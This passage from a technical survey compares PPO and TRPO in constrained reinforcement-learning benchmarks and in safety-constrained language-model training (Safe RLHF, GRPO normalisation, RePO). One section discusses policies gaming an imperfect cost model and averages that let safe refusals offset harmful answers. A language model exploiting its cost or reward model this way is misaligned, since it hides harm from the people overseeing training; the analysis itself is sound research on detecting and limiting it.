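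Ji and colleagues ran PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag on 20 navigation tasks with SafePO. TRPO-Lag earned more reward on 12 of them, including four of the five Goal tasks and four of the five Push tasks. But on six of those 12 tasks, its average cost exceeded the limit.

The Circle tasks show that a difference in reward between algorithms may not come from the base algorithm. With Point and Car, TRPO-Lag and CPO, which use second-order updates, earned about 1.7 times as much reward as unconstrained PPO, while PPO-Lag, FOCOPS and CUP, which use first-order updates, earned between 0.76 and 0.86 times as much. But PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier earned 1.72 and 1.61 times as much, so PPO's updates can't explain the lower rewards of the other three first-order methods.

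### Costs and their spread

The choice of base algorithm made little difference to whether the final policy met the cost limit. Across the 70 comparisons in the OmniSafe benchmark, the average cost was at or below the limit of 25 for 52 of the PPO versions and 54 of the TRPO versions. Early termination accounts for 14 successes on each side, but it could hardly have exceeded the limit, because it ends the episode once the cost reaches it. On five of the eight navigation tasks, both early-termination versions had a cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation, so every episode used up the whole budget and stopped early. Excluding early termination, 38 of 56 PPO versions and 40 of 56 TRPO versions met the limit.

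In SafePO's results, TRPO-Lag exceeded the limit on 12 of the 20 navigation tasks that Ji and colleagues tested, and PPO-Lag did so on six. Ray and colleagues had found a smaller violation with TRPO-Lag than with PPO-Lag, so the safer version differs between the benchmarks.

Costs also seem far more variable with PPO. In OmniSafe's navigation results, the reported spread averages 55 for PPO-Lag and 14 for TRPO-Lag. But it averages 95 for plain PPO and 22 for plain TRPO, a similar ratio, so the multiplier doesn't seem to have caused the difference. With the other mechanisms, most of it disappears:

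| Mechanism | Average spread of cost, PPO | Average spread of cost, TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 21.6 |
| Multiplier | 55.0 | 14.3 |
| PID multiplier | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Sauté | 21.4 | 29.8 |
| Simmer | 28.7 | 21.3 |
| Early termination | 1.8 | 1.1 |

PID control may have steadied PPO, as Stooke and colleagues would predict. But OmniSafe doesn't define these spreads, and some of them can't be standard deviations across five run averages. Costs are never negative, so the standard deviation of five run averages can be at most √5, or about 2.2, times their mean. FOCOPS has a cost of 31.7 ± 93.5 on Car Goal, a spread almost three times the mean. That spread must come from more than five values, probably single episodes. If the benchmark summarised some methods by episode and others by run, the difference between PPO-Lag and its PID version could come from how the spreads were calculated.

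Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by cost rate, which barely depended on the base algorithm (0.245 for PPO-Lag and 0.265 for TRPO-Lag). Later benchmarks put less emphasis on safety during training. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022), for example, excludes safe exploration during training from its scope.

Ji and colleagues compared training episodes and found that PPO-Lag swung between very safe and very unsafe policies more often than CPO. They concluded that Lagrangian methods oscillate more than methods that project or constrain each update. But PPO-Lag and CPO differ in both base algorithm and safety mechanism, so TRPO-Lag would have been a better comparison with CPO. Their other comparison, between PPO-Lag and PPO with PID control, keeps the base algorithm fixed. The PID version was strongly unsafe less often.

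### Planning problems instead of robots

These benchmarks all simulate robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead has nine environments based on industrial planning problems, such as deciding which power stations to run, when to reorder stock and when to service a compressor. Costs arise when a plan breaks a rule, for example by overfilling a store or changing a generator's output too quickly. A conventional optimisation solver can find the best achievable reward for most of these problems, so the results show how far each method falls short of it, which results from the robot benchmarks can't show.

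They trained eight algorithms from OmniSafe, again with a cost limit of 25. The table counts successes on the eight task versions in their main analysis. "Near the optimum" means a reward within 35% of the solver's at a low cost. A result is undominated if no other algorithm did at least as well on both reward and cost and better on at least one.

| Algorithm | Within the limit | Near the optimum | Undominated |
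|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| CPO | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| CRPO | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| P3O | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| SAC-Lag | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SAC-PID | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| DDPG-Lag | 1 | 0 | 1 |

TRPO-Lag ranked first on every measure, and Ramanujam and colleagues credit its combination of a trust region with a Lagrange multiplier. Their experiments can't separate the effects of the two, because they didn't include PPO-Lag. Comparing TRPO-Lag with P3O doesn't isolate the effect of the trust region, because P3O uses PPO but also has a different safety mechanism. Comparing it with CRPO doesn't either, because the paper describes CRPO's updates as PPO-style in one place and groups it with the trust-region methods in another.

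The table compares on-policy and off-policy algorithms using the same plain multiplier. TRPO stayed within the limit on five task versions, SAC on two and DDPG on one. On the simpler of the two power-station tasks, TRPO's cost was 9, SAC's was 153 and DDPG's was 108. Ramanujam and colleagues suspect that replayed data misrepresents the current policy's cost, which is consistent with the evidence on critic bias in the previous section. One exception is a task involving batteries in a power grid, where SAC-Lag had the best reward of all eight algorithms and almost no cost.

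An undominated algorithm can also perform badly. On the two plant-scheduling tasks, all eight algorithms failed. TRPO-Lag was undominated with a cost of 71 and a reward of about −12, while the solver reached 364 without violating any constraint. On the inventory task, the best learned policy earned 7,599 and TRPO-Lag 7,198. A textbook rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls below a threshold earned 10,949, within 3% of the solver, so the choice between TRPO and PPO would be a minor concern for a warehouse manager.

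### The same algorithm in different libraries

A benchmark of PPO and TRPO compares particular implementations of the two algorithms. OmniSafe tested its own implementations of the unconstrained algorithms against those in two popular general libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. Each entry gives PPO's return, then TRPO's. The training runs were probably shorter than in the main benchmark, where PPO's return on Humanoid was over 9,000.

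| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 / 4,362 | 2,607 / 2,521 | 1,781 / 3,234 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 / 3,313 | 6,299 / 4,256 | 5,075 / 7,185 |
| Hopper | 2,680 / 2,698 | 1,835 / 1,347 | 839 / 2,467 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 / 1,462 | 677 / 749 | 763 / 2,828 |
| Swimmer | 113 / 105 | 38 / 37 | 274 / 259 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 / 4,100 | 3,748 / 3,373 | 3,304 / 4,228 |

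PPO wins five of the six tasks in Tianshou, and TRPO wins five of the six in Stable-Baselines3. On Hopper, PPO's return is three times higher in OmniSafe than in Stable-Baselines3, while PPO and TRPO differ by less than 1% within OmniSafe. Tianshou's TRPO score on Walker2d may be a copying error, since it matches the score for its natural policy gradient to two decimal places. Engstrom and colleagues had shown how much small additions to the code can affect performance, and the differences between libraries suggest that such details still matter.

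Safety mechanisms don't cancel these differences. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with the code that OpenAI released for Safety Gym, dividing all returns by PPO's:

| Task | PPO-Lag, SafePO | TRPO-Lag, SafePO | PPO-Lag, OpenAI | TRPO-Lag, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Car Goal | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

TRPO-Lag leads on Point Goal only in SafePO. On Car Goal it leads in both libraries, but its lead is about half as large in OpenAI's. On Humanoid, the base algorithm makes almost no difference in either library, but switching libraries changes the return by a factor of ten or more.

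The best evidence for TRPO is its 19 wins in 20 comparisons on OmniSafe's Goal tasks. This evidence is weaker because all 20 comparisons use the same implementations of PPO and TRPO, so a poor setting in the PPO code would worsen the results of all five PPO versions at once. SafePO's results only partly confirm TRPO's advantage, since many of the same people wrote both libraries and may have carried settings from one to the other.

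### Seeds, tuning and the cost limit

Ray and colleagues used three seeds per task, and the script for OmniSafe's benchmark uses five. If OmniSafe's spreads for the multiplier are standard deviations between five runs, TRPO-Lag's lead on Car Goal is 3.3 standard errors, which is hard to explain by luck, but its lead on Point Goal is only 1.6, which luck could explain. Most of the other gaps in the navigation results are smaller still, so single rows of these tables are weak evidence.

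Tuning can also distort comparisons between matched pairs. Ray and colleagues adjusted the settings of each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and they warn that the results don't represent the best that each class could do. Giving both versions the same learning rate for the multiplier can handicap one of them, but tuning each separately makes their safety mechanisms slightly different. A fair test, which none of these benchmarks ran, would give both versions an equal tuning budget and report how sensitive each is to its settings.

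The shared cost limit of 25 is stricter on some tasks than on others. In OmniSafe's results, plain PPO had a cost of 58 on the easier Car Goal task, so meeting the limit required a 57% reduction. On the easier Car Button task, plain PPO's cost was 374, which required a 93% reduction. Ant and Humanoid required 97%. A base algorithm that performs well under a mild constraint may do badly under a severe one, in which case its average over a suite depends on how many tasks of each kind the suite includes.

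Spoor and colleagues found that the ranking of multiplier rules could change between two cost limits on the same task, and the ranking of base algorithms may be just as sensitive to the limit. At a limit of 25, OmniSafe's TRPO-Lag earned more reward than PPO-Lag on both of the harder Goal tasks. With a limit of zero on the same two tasks, PPO-Lag earned more reward in the *SB-TRPO* experiments but also had a much higher cost. Training in those experiments lasted twice as long, so the limit may not be the only reason for the reversal.

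## Constrained training of language models

The first constrained methods for training language models used PPO. Many newer ones use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic.

### A reward model, a cost model and a reference model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the CMDP, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends with the answer. No simulator can count harm the way it counts hazard steps, so two trained networks score the finished answer. The reward model R(x,y) rates how helpful answer y is to prompt x, and the cost model C(x,y) rates how harmful it is. The problem is to

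maximise E[R(x,y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ d.

The reference model π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty β keeps the policy from producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty depends on distance from this fixed reference, so it differs from TRPO's trust region, which limits distance from the latest policy and moves with every update. Under TRPO's limit alone, the policy can end far from the reference after a hundred small updates, even if each one satisfies the limit.

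An episode is usually a single answer, so the policy doesn't affect which prompt comes next. If the whole answer is treated as one action, this removes the main source of error in CPO's bound, the change in visited states. A cost surrogate that weights each answer by its probability ratio would be exact on average, but very noisy. If each of 300 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the answer is about 20. PPO and GRPO therefore use a separate ratio for each token, but this brings the error back because each ratio ignores changes in the probability of earlier tokens.

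Violations during training also matter less than for a robot, since usually no user reads the harmful answers.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a cost model on both the marks and the rankings, so that a positive score means unsafe and a negative one means safe. They wanted every answer to score at most zero, but settled for a limit on the average score because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter rule.

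The base algorithm is PPO with a learned multiplier, and the loss is divided by 1 + λ. If the KL penalty were part of the reward alone, this division would weaken it as λ rose. Dai and colleagues therefore put half of the penalty in the reward and half in the cost. With k for the log-ratio between policy and reference,

[ (R − βk/2) − λ(C + βk/2) ] / (1 + λ) = (R − λC)/(1 + λ) − βk/2,

so the weight on k stays at β/2 whatever λ is.

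Two details of the published method could make it less responsive or less stable. Its loss clips the cost term with the same minimum as the reward term, although training raises one and lowers the other. Taken literally, this clipping works backwards. It never stops the probability of a costly token from falling, but it removes the gradient once that probability has risen by more than 10%. P3O avoids the problem by taking the maximum for cost, and combining the advantages before clipping would also work. The other detail is the multiplier update,

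ln λ ← ln λ + αλ · (average cost − limit),

which slows down when λ is small. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ needs about 114 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1. The plain additive rule would need 12.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by crowdworkers, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Each round used new prompts, labels, and reward and cost models, so these results reflect the whole procedure. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 is better evidence for the multiplier. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

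Later work keeps much of this design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that also process images, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PPO with reward and cost models from the same project.

### Replacing the critics with a group of answers

Constrained PPO needs value estimates for both reward and cost, and a critic for a language model is often another large language model. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and gives answer i the advantage

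A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. A related method, RLOO, compares each answer with the average of the others. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as the formulas in *Token Buncher* (2025) show. RLOO builds on REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method.

The multiplier update is the same for language models, since each batch of newly sampled answers provides an average cost. *Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* (2026) shows for a GRPO method that if the multiplier λ converges to a positive value, the expected cost equals the limit.

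The policy update depends more on the base algorithm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's normalisation interferes with the multiplier, although it also states that any policy optimisation method can perform the update.

### How normalisation changes the multiplier

Let σ_R and σ_C be the standard deviations of reward and cost within a group, and R̄ and C̄ the averages. If GRPO normalises the two separately, the advantage is

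(R − R̄)/σ_R − λ(C − C̄)/σ_C = (1/σ_R) · [ (R − R̄) − (λσ_R/σ_C)(C − C̄) ].

The effective multiplier is therefore λσ_R/σ_C. With λ = 1, σ_R = 2 and σ_C = 0.5, it is 4, so avoiding one unit of cost is worth four units of reward instead of one.

If both standard deviations were the same for every prompt, a learned λ would settle at a quarter of its usual value. But on another prompt, with σ_R = 1 and σ_C = 2, the effective multiplier is 0.5. The average cost can still meet the limit, because the multiplier update uses the unnormalised cost. But the policy gives avoiding harm eight times as much weight, relative to reward, on the first prompt as on the second, so it will generally earn less reward than the limit allows.

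Joint normalisation computes R − λC first and then divides the result by its standard deviation. This keeps the multiplier at λ within each group. But if all the answers in a group have the same reward, the standard deviation is λσ_C and λ cancels, so the advantage is −(C − C̄)/σ_C whether λ is 0.01 or 10.

This may explain what Girgis and colleagues saw in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Under joint normalisation, even a fixed penalty weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated steps onto lava. With learned multipliers, the agent stayed far below its permitted violation rates and learned less reliably. Separate normalisation let its violation rates rise to the permitted levels, and it reached the goal more often.

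Girgis and colleagues also argue that, under joint normalisation, changing one multiplier alters the balance between the reward and the other constraints. The shared denominator can't alter this balance within a single group, because it scales every term equally, but it does change how much one group counts relative to another.

The table shows four treatments of the two prompts above, with λ = 1. The last row uses fixed standard deviations of 1.5 for reward and 1 for cost.

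| Treatment | Multiplier, first prompt | Multiplier, second prompt | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate normalisation | 4 | 0.5 | varies between prompts |
| Joint normalisation | 1 | 1 | λ cancels when rewards are equal |
| Subtracting the average only | 1 | 1 | step size depends on the scale of the scores |
| Fixed standard deviations | 1.5 | 1.5 | values may become outdated |

Girgis and colleagues recommend separate normalisation, as does *GDPO* (2026) for training with several rewards. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it for robot models that follow written instructions. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) instead drops division by the standard deviation, because dividing doesn't preserve the gradient of the Lagrangian. This is the cleanest solution in theory, but *GDPO* tested it without constraints and found no improvement in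 convergence or final performance. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation once and then freezes them. Doing this for a cost would leave a constant factor that a learned λ can compensate for.

PPO can have the same problem. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains a coding model with PPO and two multipliers, and standardises the reward and cost advantages separately before combining them. If the code computes the standard deviations over a whole batch, as is usual, all prompts in an update at least share effective multipliers.

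### PPO and GRPO under the same constraints

Girgis and colleagues also compared GRPO with PPO-Lag under identical constraints. In the first experiment, a model with three billion parameters planned routes for a car. It had to meet each of three constraints in 99% of scenes: avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and travel in the correct direction. In the recovery scenes, the car starts from a poor position or heading.

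| Measure | PPO-Lag | GRPO, joint | GRPO, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes: no at-fault collision | 98.6% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Ordinary scenes: on drivable area | 89.1% | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary scenes: progress | 0.721 | 0.868 | 0.796 |
| Ordinary scenes: overall score | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Recovery scenes: no at-fault collision | 89.5% | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| Recovery scenes: on drivable area | 81.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
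| Recovery scenes: overall score | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |

PPO collided less often, but GRPO with separate normalisation left the road less often. On ordinary scenes, GRPO had at-fault collisions three times as often as PPO (4.3% against 1.4%), despite its higher overall score. On recovery scenes, changing GRPO's normalisation moved the overall score by 0.08, four times as much as replacing GRPO with PPO. On ordinary scenes, the two changes had similar effects. The results do not include the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

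In the second experiment, models had to solve school mathematics problems in as few tokens as possible while getting at least a minimum share of answers right. Two other constraints covered format. Each entry gives the share of test problems answered correctly and the average length.

| Model size and required share | PPO-Lag | GRPO, joint | GRPO, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 75% | 60.4% / 347 | 64.0% / 247 | 71.2% / 293 |
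| 3 billion, 90% | 64.2% / 753 | 75.1% / 335 | 80.2% / 350 |
| 7 billion, 95% | 89.1% / 328 | 73.1% / 120 | 88.7% / 257 |

GRPO with separate normalisation did better than PPO on the two smaller models. On the largest, it was about as accurate as PPO and gave shorter answers. The three-billion-parameter model trained with PPO wrote the longest answers and followed the format less often than the 1.5-billion one, so poor tuning may explain part of PPO's deficit. All the methods met their constraints on the training problems, but none reached the required accuracy on the test problems, so a constraint that holds on the training prompts may fail on new ones.

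### Costs that the policy can game

A robot's step in a hazard always has a cost of 1, but a cost model can be wrong. The combined cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Training favours answers that the cost model scores low, including harmful ones that it scores too low. The multiplier can't correct this error, just as it can't correct the bias in SAC's critic. In this case fresh data doesn't help either, because the error is in the cost itself.

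The reference penalty also limits this kind of gaming. *SafeDojo* sets that penalty to zero and relies on clipping, which limits how far the policy moves in each update but not how far it drifts in total.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the cost model's evaluations with GPT-4's. It also introduces RePO, which, like Safe RLHF, uses PPO. SACPO instead learns directly from stored preference pairs, without sampling answers from the current policy.

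| Model and method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, untrained | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
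| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

"Untrained" means before safety training. On Alpaca, Safe RLHF widened the gap between the two judges from 20 to 39 percentage points, which is consistent with gaming. But GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so poor generalisation could also explain the wider gap. By GPT-4's count, SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on Alpaca but much worse on Llama, so we can't tell from these results whether on-policy training is necessary.

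### Rare severe answers

Safe RLHF's average cost on Llama was well below zero, yet the cost model rated 23% of the answers unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. If a very safe refusal scores −10 and a harmful answer scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the refusal offsets the harmful answer. This can't happen with the hazard robot because its costs are never negative.

Non-negative costs would only partly solve the problem. If they average at most 1, no more than 10% of answers can have a cost above 10, but *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that any share below 10% is possible.

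RePO replaces C with max(0, C), so safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones, and its penalty weight never falls. The method needs only a score for each answer, so it could also work with GRPO, although normalisation would again change the weight.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's and trains with RLOO. A version based only on the highest costs produced 97% safe answers, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF under the same cost model. Safe RLHF normally runs on PPO, so this comparison probably changes the base algorithm as well as the constraint. The constraint counts reductions in cost but ignores increases. In the version that weights all costs equally, a policy that lowers the cost of half its answers by 20 meets the required improvement of 10 even if its worst 1% of answers become far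 more harmful.

A safety check after training need not depend on the base algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests the finished model on held-out data and releases it only if it passes, which guarantees with high probability that a released model meets the constraint. The test works equally well after PPO, GRPO or SACPO, but errors in the cost model carry over to its results, and its guarantee covers only prompts like those in the held-out data.
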